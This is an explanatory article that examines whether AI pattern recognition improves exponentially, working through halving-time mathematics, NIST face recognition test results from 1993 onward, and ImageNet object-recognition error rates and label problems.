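# Is AI's improvement at pattern recognition exponential? The evidence from vision and medicine

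## What exponential improvement in pattern recognition would mean

Pattern recognition is the task of assigning an input, such as an image, to the right category or identity using learned regularities. Examples include naming the animal in a photograph, matching a traveller's face to a passport picture and marking a mammogram as suspicious. Computers have become much better at such tasks since the early 2010s, when researchers turned to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. People often call this improvement exponential. Whether it is exponential in the mathematical sense depends on which quantity is plotted.

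Some writers use "pattern recognition" more broadly. Our World in Data's *Scaling up AI*, for instance, suggests viewing today's AI models as very sophisticated pattern recognition systems, which would include chatbots as well as face matchers. The narrower sense is easier to measure because each input has a right answer, so a tester can count the errors.

### Learning from labelled examples

A developer starts with a training set of images that people have labeled with the correct categories. The neural network receives each image as a list of pixel values, and layers of arithmetic turn that list into a score for each category. The adjustable numbers in those layers, called parameters, start out random, so the first guesses are no better than chance. The training program compares the scores with the labels, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the mismatch,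 and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. After many rounds, the network gives the correct category the highest score for most of the training images.

That result alone proves little, since a large network can memorise its examples. Testers therefore score the network on images that were not in its training data, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. If a benchmark stays the same for years, testers can use it to compare old systems with new ones, as long as its items stay out of the training data. Sometimes they do not. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts evidence that language models had memorised parts of a well-known software benchmark.

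A single error rate can also mislead, especially in medicine. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people screened have a disease. A program that declares everyone healthy has an error rate of only 1%, but misses all 10 cases. Doctors therefore use sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears. This program has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%.

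Most recognition systems produce a score, and the user picks the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. If a program finds 8 of the 10 patients and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy people, and its successor finds 9 and wrongly flags 198, missed cases have halved but false alarms have doubled. The developer may have only lowered the threshold. A fall in missed cases is clear evidence of better recognition only if specificity has not dropped.

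### The exponential and the logistic curve

A quantity follows an exponential curve if it changes by the same factor in every equal interval of time. For a falling error rate the formula is

E(t) = E₀ · 2^(−t/h)

where E₀ is the error rate at the start, t the time elapsed and h the halving time. Two dated measurements, E₁ at time t₁ and E₂ at time t₂, give the halving time:

h = (t₂ − t₁) / log₂(E₁/E₂)

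The logarithm is the number of halvings between the two dates. An error rate that falls from 10% to 3% in five years has halved about 1.74 times, so h is about 2.9 years. For a quantity that grows, the minus sign in the exponent becomes a plus and h becomes a doubling time.

A halving time can be calculated from any two points on a falling series, but it stays constant only if the decline is exponential. It did not stay constant for error rates on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. According to figures collected by the blogger srconstantin in *Performance trends in AI* (2017), the best programs misread 0.7% to 0.8% of the digits in 1998, 0.4% within five years and 0.23% within fifteen. These figures give a halving time of five to six years for the first period and more than twelve for the second.

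A logistic curve has the shape of an S and flattens towards a ceiling:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r sets the steepness, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. The score at t₀ is half of K. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly K · e^(r(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.69/r (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded). Long after t₀, the remaining gap, K − y, shrinks exponentially, halving in the same time.

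If accuracy follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the error rate falls exponentially as accuracy nears that ceiling. People can therefore correctly describe the same system's progress as S-shaped or exponential, depending on whether they measure accuracy or error.

### One series on three axes

In an invented example, a system's error rate is 32% in the first year and halves every year after that. The table shows its accuracy, the negative natural logarithm of its error rate, and its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones).

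| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | −ln(error) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 68% | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | 1.83 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 8% | 92% | 2.53 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 4% | 96% | 3.22 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 2% | 98% | 3.91 | 3.89 |

Plotted as accuracy, progress seems to be slowing to a halt, with yearly gains of 16, 8, 4 and 2 percentage points. Plotted as log error, the same progress is a straight line that rises 0.69 a year. The log-odds line is nearly straight, with yearly steps of 0.90, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.71. It differs from log error only by the logarithm of the accuracy, which approaches zero as accuracy nears 100%.

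The two transformed axes differ at low accuracies. Extended backwards, the invented series gives an error rate of 64% one year before the start and an impossible 128% two years before. Log-odds has no upper or lower limit, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is a straight line with slope r on a log-odds axis. At high accuracies, the choice of axis makes little difference.

The accuracy axis is easy to misread. In January 2017 srconstantin looked at accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, and wrote that progress was levelling off. Readers objected, and the author withdrew the claim. About three weeks later, the same author's post *More on progress in image recognition* (2017) plotted the negative log of the error rate on ImageNet and six other image datasets. On that scale, progress looked linear on ImageNet and some of the others, and every dataset trended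 upward with the possible exception of MNIST.

Log error also has a weakness, because it depends on the quality of the answer key. Suppose that 2% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and a system's true error rate halves every year, from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1%. Its measured error rate will be about 10%, 6%, 4% and 3%, so the halving time computed from the scores will lengthen from 1.4 years to 1.7 and then 2.4. Real benchmarks can have even more errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, have errors in their reference answers.

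Scores also have a floor, since guessing among four options gets about a quarter of the questions right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that a benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle, because good and extremely good models both score 100%, and bad and very bad models both score 0%. Models now pass through that middle quickly, so a single benchmark seldom covers a long trend.

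### Inputs, errors and ability

Someone who says AI is improving exponentially may mean that its inputs are growing exponentially, its errors are shrinking exponentially, or its ability is growing exponentially. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

The case that AI's inputs have grown exponentially is strong. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) states that the training compute of frontier models, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. Error tends to fall as compute grows, but not necessarily at the same pace, so exponential growth in compute doesn't by itself show exponential improvement in pattern recognition.

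Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compare computing resources with AI research output over several decades. Computing resources doubled roughly every two years, while the yearly output of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years. In the formula they fit to these data, doubling the computing power while the number of researchers stays the same raises output by only about 15%. They assume that AI research receives a constant share of all computing, though they doubt this for recent years. Their index of benchmark results doubles faster than the output of papers and patents, every two and a half to three years. Part of that growth comes from adding new tests, so the index does not give a halving time for errors on any one test.

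The claim about errors is the easiest of the three to check. It is true exactly when errors on a fixed test halve at regular intervals.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* also makes the claim about ability. It starts from the time horizon, a measure introduced by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and 2025. From this trend, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* concludes that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year". The arithmetic is correct for task length, but whether a system that completes tasks three times as long is three times as capable depends on the kind of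 scale that capability has.

Exponential growth means multiplication by a constant factor, so it needs a ratio scale, such as kelvins, which has a true zero and on which "twice as much" makes sense. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences have meaning but ratios do not, because the zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. An ordinal scale only ranks. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a note on the psychologist who drew up the standard classification of scales, gives the example of mineral hardness, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the gap between two numbers has no fixed size. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, counts training time and energy use as ratio scales and a leaderboard of models as merely ordinal. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies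 Are Misleading*, object to using this typology to guide statistical practice, but the point about zero does not depend on that use.

An error rate passes this test, because zero errors is a true zero and 2% is half as many mistakes as 4%. Ability is harder to measure on such a scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that a pupil who gets six sums out of ten right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. The meaning of a score also depends on which problems are in the benchmark. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of a model whose score on 300 mathematics problems suddenly jumps by 20 points. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that solves 60 similar problems.

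Odds partly solve this problem. A system that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, and one that answers a third has odds of 1 to 2, so the better system has twice the odds. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that some specialists treat "twice the odds" as a meaningful statement about a test taker, while others reply that any transformation that preserves the order of the ability scores would be just as valid. The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about ability in general. Odds describe success on the test's questions, and inferring skill at recognising things from them requires an assumption that the scores cannot confirm.

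### Three hypotheses

If improvement is exponential, the error rate on a fixed test should halve in a roughly constant time until faulty labels account for most of the remaining errors. A measure without an upper limit should grow by the same factor each year. If the halving time lengthens well before faulty labels start to limit progress, that counts against the exponential hypothesis.

Every percentage score flattens eventually, so the S-shaped hypothesis is informative only if it means that progress slows for some reason other than the limits of the test. In that case, the log-odds line would bend, or a measure with no ceiling would level off. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues for a plateau but grants that data alone cannot in general rule out either curve.

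The domain-limited hypothesis is that progress is fast on some tasks but little of it carries over to others. In 2017 srconstantin found abrupt gains from deep learning in image and speech recognition, but none above the existing trend in chess, go or the processing of written language. The finding about language is long out of date, but progress could still differ between tasks even if the fast-improving tasks change. This hypothesis is compatible with either curve, since errors could halve every year on one benchmark and barely fall on a similar one. Testing it requires results for the same system on several tasks, or on one task with images from a new source, such as another hospital's scanners.

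## Face recognition in United States government tests since 1993

A face recognition program judges whether two photographs show the same person. The United States government has sponsored independent tests of such programs since 1993, and its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now runs them. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of matching faces that leading programs missed fell from 79% to 0.3%. Progress was slow in the 1990s, fast in the 2000s, slow again in the early 2010s and then very fast, so it was not steadily exponential. Part of the gain came from better photographs.

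### How the tests work

Developers send NIST compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own computers without retraining or adjusting it. The software turns each photograph into a compact set of numbers called a template, compares two templates and returns a similarity score. If the score is above the chosen threshold, the two photographs count as a match.

The developers never see the test photographs. A developer who had them could adjust a program until it scored well on those faces without making it any better with new ones. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*, the NIST computer scientist Patrick Grother calls testing on withheld images "the gold standard" because it leaves fewer opportunities to cheat. Developers do learn from taking part, since NIST gave them technical feedback between the rounds of its 2018 evaluation (NIST, 2019). But they cannot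 train on the test faces, so memorised images do not explain the falling error rates.

In verification, or one-to-one matching, the program checks a person's claimed identity by comparing their photograph with the one on file, as at a passport gate. It can accept the wrong person (a false match) or reject the right one (a miss). Loosening the threshold for a match reduces misses but increases false matches, so NIST fixes the false-match rate, for instance at 1 in 1,000, and reports the miss rate at that setting.

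In one-to-many search, the program looks for one face in a database that can hold millions. NIST scores this in two ways, which Grother calls "investigation" and "lights out" in his slides. In an investigation, the program lists the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, and a human reviews them. NIST usually counts a miss when the right person is not at the top of the list. In lights-out search, the program returns only faces that score above a threshold. NIST sets the threshold so that, for example, 1 in 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database produces a false candidate. The program can rank the right person first and still miss if that person's score is below the threshold.

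### Verification from 1993 to 2010

The table gives the miss rates of leading programs at a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000. The figures come from *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues) and *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011). The halving times follow from the formula in the previous section.

| Year | Photographs | Miss rate | Halving time |
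|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Studio portraits | 79% | – |
| 1997 | Studio portraits | 54% | 7.3 years since 1993 |
| 2002 | Visa photographs | 20% | 3.5 years since 1997 |
| 2006 | Laboratory portraits | about 1% | 0.9 years since 2002 |
| 2006 | Visa photographs | 2.6% | 1.4 years since 2002 |
| 2010 | Visa photographs | 0.3% | 1.3 years since 2006 (visa) |

From 1993 to the laboratory result of 2006, the miss rate halved 6.3 times in 13 years, or once every 2.1 years. An exponential curve drawn through those two results would pass through 21% in 1997 and 3.8% in 2002, but the measured rates were 54% and 20%. More than two thirds of the halvings came between 2002 and 2006, and the average pace does not match any of the three intervals between results.

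The 1993 figure is also less reliable than the others. Researchers obtained it later by running a version of eigenfaces, an early method, under a 1996 test protocol, and someone had to give the program the position of the eyes. The 1997 program found the face by itself, so the gain over those four years was somewhat larger than the miss rates show.

### Better photographs and better programs

The 2006 laboratory portraits were much easier to recognise than the visa photographs of 2002. The visa pictures were small and heavily compressed, with about 75 pixels between the centres of the eyes. The laboratory portraits came from a 6-megapixel camera under controlled lighting and had about 400 pixels between the eyes.

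Phillips and colleagues measured the difference by running the same old-fashioned program on each set. It missed 80% of the matches among the visa photographs but only 39% among the laboratory portraits, so better pictures alone cut the misses by about half. On the studio portraits of the 1990s, the program missed 87%. Because this is close to its result on the visa photographs, Phillips and colleagues consider the 1997 and 2002 results roughly comparable.

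The testers also ran the new 2006 programs on the old visa photographs. The best miss rate was 2.6%, down from 20% in 2002, so better programs account for a factor of 7.7. The total improvement, from 20% to 1%, was a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about 2.6 came from sharper, more evenly lit pictures and from programs that could use the extra detail.

In 2010 a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.3% on the visa photographs. The photographs and the false-match rate stayed the same from 2002 to 2010, and the halving time barely changed, from 1.4 years to 1.3, as the exponential hypothesis predicts. In a series that uses the laboratory result for 2006, the halving time lengthens from 0.9 years to 2.3, but only because that series switches to easier photographs in 2006 and back in 2010.

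However, there are only three measurements, and each depends on the best program that happened to enter. In 2006 that was Toshiba's, which was designed for low-resolution pictures such as passport photographs and missed 2.6%. The next four programs missed about 5%. Without Toshiba's entry, the halving times would have been 2 years and then 1 year, and progress would have appeared to accelerate over the same period.

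### Searching millions of faces

NIST first reported results for one-to-many search in 2010. According to NIST (2018), the best programs failed in 5% of searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. These rates give a halving time of about 12 years between 2010 and 2014, and about 0.9 years between 2014 and 2018.

Most of these dates are when the reports were published. Developers had submitted the "2014" programs in October 2013. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) repeated the 2013 test exactly in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, using programs from June 2018, the same collection of police photographs and a database of 1.6 million people. Without a threshold, the lowest miss rate fell from 4.1% to 0.23%, a halving time of 1.1 years. With a threshold that allowed false candidates in 1 in 1,000 searches, it fell from 9.7% to 1.6%, a halving time of 1.8 years. The programs,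 faces and dates are comparable across the two measures, so the pace depends on how NIST counts a miss.

The figure for 2010 is uncertain. In the original evaluation, the best program succeeded about 92% of the time, so it missed 8%, not 5%. But according to the 2018 evaluation, NEC, whose programs led in both years, cut its misses by about 30% between 2010 and 2013, which would put the 2010 rate just below 6%. NIST's *Performance of Facial Recognition Software Continues to Improve* also reports reductions of 10% to almost 30% for the four groups that entered both tests. A 30% cut over three and a half years means that misses halved about every seven years. Even if the 2010 rate was 8%, errors fell at least three times as fast after 2013 as before.

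After 2013, developers replaced their older techniques, wholly or in part, with convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image and had greatly improved object recognition in 2012. These networks work much better when lighting is poor or heads are turned. In 2018, at least 28 developers had a program that beat the best one from 2013, although the weakest entrants still missed more than half of the faces.

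NIST's press release describes face recognition as "improving at an increasing rate". Because there are no results between 2013 and 2018, an abrupt drop in the error rate would look the same as a steady exponential decline. The company results suggest that much of the change came in jumps. On a newer set of photographs with 12 million people, NEC's best-known error rate without a threshold fell tenfold in four months, from 3.2% in June 2018 to 0.31% in October. Microsoft's best program had already reached 0.45% in June, so the improvement for the field as a whole was much smaller.

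### The comparison with Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In 2018 Grother and Brian Martin, a research director at the face recognition company Idemia, told Route Fifty that face recognition was improving at that speed, if not faster. If "improving" means that errors halve every two years, the claim can be tested against the NIST results.

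| Test and period | Misses fell by a factor of | Moore's law would give |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, 1993–1997 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Verification, 1997–2002 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Verification on visa photographs, 2002–2006 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Verification on visa photographs, 2006–2010 | 8.7 | 4 |
| Search without a threshold, 2010–2013 | about 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Search without a threshold, 2013–2018 | 18 | 5 |
| Search at a fixed false-positive rate, 2013–2018 | 6 | 5 |

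The claim holds for the five years before the interview and for most of the 2000s, but not for the 1990s or for 2010–2013. From 1993 to 2006, misses fell by a factor of 79, while Moore's law would give a factor of about 90. These figures are close only because the slow and fast periods happen to cancel out.

A similar pace also does not mean that faster chips caused the improvement, which Grother and Martin credited mainly to better software. Grother noted that little had changed in hardware apart from the spread of cameras, which helped developers collect large numbers of photographs.

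### Webcam, profile and aged photographs

Most of these results come from cooperative people facing a camera. Phillips and colleagues found in 2006 that the best program missed 0.8% of the laboratory portraits under controlled lighting. When the second photograph of each pair came from uncontrolled lighting, the lowest miss rate was 11%. People also find such pairs hard to match, and at a false-match rate of 5%, six of the seven programs did at least as well as 26 university students on 80 moderately difficult pairs of unfamiliar faces.

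By late 2018 the miss rates were much lower, but they still differed between kinds of photograph. The table shows results for three leading programs in the tests NIST published in 2019. Journalists and amateurs took the unconstrained photographs.

| Program and search setting | Police photographs | Webcam | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, no threshold | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| NEC, no threshold | 0.3% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
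| Yitu, no threshold | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft, false candidates in 1% of searches | 1.2% | 4.1% | 34.4% |
| NEC, false candidates in 1% of searches | 0.4% | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| Yitu, false candidates in 1% of searches | 0.7% | 1.7% | 30.6% |

In 2013, searches with webcam pictures failed about three times as often as searches with better pictures. In 2018, three programs run without a threshold still failed two to four times as often with webcam pictures. The two tests were set up differently, but the similar ratios suggest that errors on poor pictures fell about as fast as errors on good ones.

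Recognition of profile photographs lagged further behind, by about eight years on one comparison. In late 2018, a few programs could match a profile photograph to a database of frontal ones almost as accurately as the best programs of about 2010 had matched frontal photographs to each other. NIST describes matching across this 90-degree change of viewpoint as a long-sought milestone.

To study ageing, NIST enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched for them with 10.3 million photographs taken up to 18 years later. NEC's June 2018 program missed about 2% at intervals of up to two years and 12.4% at the longest interval. Its October program missed 0.3% and 0.4% at the same intervals. Other companies had not caught up with NEC. One Microsoft program's miss rate rose from 0.3% to 1.6% as the interval lengthened. With a threshold that allowed false candidates in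 1 in 1,000 searches, it rose from 2.7% to 25.9%.

At strict thresholds, ageing causes more misses because an old photograph of the right person may score lower than a recent one of a lookalike. Twins are the extreme case of lookalikes. The leading programs of 2018 could not tell identical twins apart and confused most fraternal twins of the same sex. NIST estimates that the database contains hundreds of thousands of twins. If faces do not contain enough information to separate some of these people, misses at a strict false-positive rate will eventually reach a real plateau, which neither better programs nor cleaner labels would remove.

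### Results since 2018

Search without a threshold was already close to the limits of the test in 2018. The lowest miss rate NIST recorded that year was 0.038%, or 58 failures in 154,549 searches, when a reviewer could look through the first 50 candidates. Some of these failures involved injured or much older faces, but others came from wrong identity labels, side views and images that did not show a face.

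When error rates are low, faulty test images can distort the measured trend. NEC's best program of late 2018 had a miss rate of 0.31% with one recent photograph per person. When NIST set aside the images known to be faulty, the same program's miss rate was 0.13%. NIST (2021) later removed profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and similar images, which lowered the miss rates of all programs. Comparing results from before and after that change therefore overstates progress.

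NIST now updates its results as developers submit new programs. It has also renamed the recognition tests the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, or FRTE, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* reports that accuracy was still improving overall in both verification and search in July 2024. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% in search that month, at a fixed false-positive rate.

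The estimated rate of improvement depends on which earlier result is used as the baseline. In late 2018 NEC's algorithm missed 0.4% of the police photographs when NIST allowed false candidates in 1% of searches. It missed 5.8% in a database of 12 million people when NIST allowed them in 0.1%. The miss rate's halving time is about four years measured from the 0.4% result and about one year measured from the 5.8% result. Determining whether the decline has slowed or remained exponential would require repeating the test with the same photographs, database and threshold.

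Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes the 2026 results of a verification program that ranked 112th in its best category, among more than 350 programs. It missed 1.08% of matches between border photographs at a false-match rate of one in a million. The leading programs of 2006 missed about the same share of matches between laboratory portraits at a false-match rate of one in a thousand. The comparison can't give a halving time because the photographs and thresholds differ, but it does show a large improvement well below the top of the rankings.

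In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place in most of the search tests and cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. At a rate of 40% in exactly one year, errors would halve about every 1.4 years, close to the pace on visa photographs in the 2000s. But the company compares its new program only with its own earlier one and gives no miss rates. If a competitor held the record in 2025, the best score in the field may have improved by much less.

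## Object recognition on ImageNet since 2010

The type of neural network that greatly improved face recognition after 2013 had already succeeded in 2012 at recognising everyday objects, in a contest called the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. The contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.25%. The error rate halved every 1.9 years on average, but the halving time was 2.6 years from 2010 to 2012, 1.4 years from 2012 to 2015 and about 3 years from 2015 to 2017. Scores on ImageNet have risen little since about 2020. Faulty labels account for most of the remaining errors, but progress has also slowed on correctly labelled photographs.

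### Categories and scoring

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that researchers sorted by the objects in them. The contest used 1,000 categories, including strawberries, container ships and about 120 breeds of dog. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and tested them on 100,000 others, whose labels the organisers withheld.

Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. With only one guess, a program could correctly name the apple and still be marked wrong, so the organisers allowed five. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the official label. The top-1 error is the share for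 which the first guess does not match.

The organisers changed 321 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. They still consider the results comparable, because the number of categories and the amount of training data stayed about the same.

### Winning results from 2010 to 2017

The table shows the lowest top-5 error each year among programs trained only on the supplied photographs. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the figure for 2015, and the last two are on ImageNet's website.

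| Year | Top-5 error | Fall since the year before | Halving time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 7.8 years |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 2.1 years |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 1.2 years |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% | 1.1 years |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 17% | 3.7 years |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | 2.4 years |

The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages, and only the second learned from examples. First, formulas written by engineers summarised the edges and textures in small patches of a picture. A learning program then worked out which summaries went with which category.

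In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network, now known as AlexNet, that learned both stages from raw pixels. According to the team's description in ImageNet (2012), the network had five layers of small filters, three layers that combined their output, and 60 million parameters. Training took about a week on two graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. To discourage the network from memorising its examples, the team used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step.

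The runner-up in 2012 used the older two-stage approach and got 26.2% of the photographs wrong, slightly more than the 2011 winner's 25.8%. Without AlexNet, the record might not have improved that year. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by the research group AI Impacts, concludes that AlexNet did not put progress more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. At the pace of 2010–2011, the fall from 25.8% to AlexNet's 16.4% would have taken about five years, although two contests are weak evidence of a trend.

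Most teams used convolutional networks in 2013. The winner, the company Clarifai, averaged the outputs of several such networks. In 2014, Google's GoogLeNet analysed each picture at several scales and used extra layers to compress the data, which allowed a deeper and wider network with little extra computation.

Very deep networks were still hard to train. In 2015 a team at Microsoft made this much easier with the residual network, or ResNet. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its output to its input, so the block has to learn only a correction and can pass the data on unchanged if no correction is useful. This let the team train a network with 152 layers, while the runner-up of 2014 had at most 19. A single ResNet had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation photographs, a separate set with public labels, according to a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance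 range in ImageNet*. The winning entry combined several networks and had an error of 3.6%. The 2017 winners added small modules that strengthen or weaken each filter's output depending on the whole picture.

The number of entries also rose, from 15 in 2011 to 172 in 2016, before falling to 115 in 2017, according to Park and colleagues. The best of 172 entries will probably beat the best of 15 even if the typical entry is no better, so part of the improvement may reflect the number of entries.

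### The slowdown after 2015

With 100,000 test photographs, chance has little effect on the results. Russakovsky and colleagues put GoogLeNet's error between 6.4% and 6.9% with 99.9% confidence. The longer halving time after 2015 therefore needs another explanation, and faulty labels may provide it. If 1.8% of the test photographs had labels that no program could match in five guesses, the error above 1.8% would have halved about once a year both from 2012 to 2015 and from 2015 to 2017.

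Results from the contest's localisation task, which also required a program to draw a box around the object, suggest that labels don't fully explain the slowdown. According to Park and colleagues, the winning error fell from 34% in 2012 to 9% in 2015 and 6.2% in 2017, so the halving time rose from 1.6 years to 3.7. These errors were still well above the supposed floor, and subtracting 1.8 points from each still leaves the halving time rising from 1.4 years to 2.8. The systems seem to have improved more slowly after 2015, at least compared with the exceptional year in which ResNet appeared, when localisation error fell from 25% to 9%.

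### The human error rate of 5%

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a top-5 error of 4.94% and presented it as the first result to beat the human error rate of 5.1%, a figure based on one person's performance.

Russakovsky and colleagues tested two annotators, who worked with a list of all 1,000 categories and 13 example pictures of each. The first practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 test photographs at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the first annotator's test photographs wrong.

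The first annotator's error rate of 5.1% comes from a sample of 1,500 images, so its margin of error is about one percentage point either way. The program's error rate was 4.94%, and the difference is much too small to show that it was better than even this one person.

The human annotator and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. Of the annotator's errors, 37% were confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and 24% happened because the annotator didn't realise the right category was on the list. These errors have more to do with specialist knowledge and memory than with eyesight. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, and the annotator made no errors of that kind. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautions that its result doesn't show that machines recognise objects better than people in general.

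In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues later tested five trained people and counted any valid label for a photograph as correct. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five, so on this test machines caught up with people about five years later than the 2015 result suggested.

### Constantin's straight lines

Sarah Constantin withdrew her claim of a slowdown because the logarithm of the error rate on ImageNet seemed to fall in a straight line. The contest results support that description. A least-squares line through the log errors of the seven winners from 2010 to 2016 accounts for 97% of their variation and implies that the error halved every 1.7 years. It predicts an error of 1.9% for 2017, close to the actual 2.25%. But a line can fit so few points well despite large changes of pace, and here the error fell slowly at first, then quickly,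 then more slowly again.

Constantin also reasoned that if log error falls steadily while computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the returns to computing power must be roughly constant. She wrote that the marginal returns to graphics processors and training data had not been falling.

The mathematics supports only a weaker claim. If computing power C doubles every d years and the error E halves every h years, then

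E = E₀ · (C/C₀)^(−d/h)

where E₀ and C₀ are the starting values. Each doubling of computing power removes the same share of the remaining errors, but each doubling also takes twice as much additional hardware as the one before. Going from 1,000 processors to 2,000 has the same effect as going from one to two. The return on each additional processor therefore falls, even though the return on each doubling is constant.

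If computing power doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, each doubling removed more than half of the errors. If the winners' training compute instead doubled every five to six months, as it did for frontier models, each doubling removed only 15% to 18% of them.

Even these figures overstate the effect of computing power, because they attribute the whole improvement to it. AlexNet and ResNet also introduced new designs, and researchers learned to reach the same accuracy with less computation. srconstantin's first post, from January 2017, had already included more direct evidence from the Chinese company Baidu. Doubling the number of processors made training faster, but the accuracy a network reached in a fixed time rose less than proportionally. Baidu held the method constant, which is necessary for testing returns to computing power, but measured accuracy rather than log error.

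### Top-1 accuracy after the contest

The contest ended in 2017, but researchers kept using its photographs, and AI Index (2019) describes gradual further improvement. Most researchers now report top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation photographs. These scores cannot be used to continue the top-5 series, because one guess is much more likely to miss the official label than five are.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, tested ten models of the 2020s on the validation photographs, excluding those that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. EVA-02, a 2023 model described in a journal in 2024, had the highest score with the official labels, 91.33%. EfficientNet-L2, from about 2020, scored 89.82%. The error rate therefore fell from 10.2% to 8.7% over three or four years, which implies a halving time of more than a decade.

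Two models are not a full record of the best scores, but Codesota's *ImageNet-1K*, which collects published results, also shows no meaningful change in the best score for more than two years. It classes ImageNet as saturated, along with many other benchmarks.

General-purpose models do much worse on this test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in 2026, matched the official label on only 72.5% of the photographs. The gap exists partly because the specialised models were trained on ImageNet's own labels.

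### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Many of the labels are unreliable because of how ImageNet's makers collected them. They searched the web for pictures of a category and asked people to confirm that the pictures fitted it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that when annotators compared several possible labels, they selected another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the photographs.

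Russakovsky and colleagues estimated in 2014 that only 0.3% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, after finding about 5 wrong labels among 1,500 photographs. They found these while examining the mistakes of one person and one program, so they could easily have missed a wrong label that was among the five guesses allowed for each photograph.

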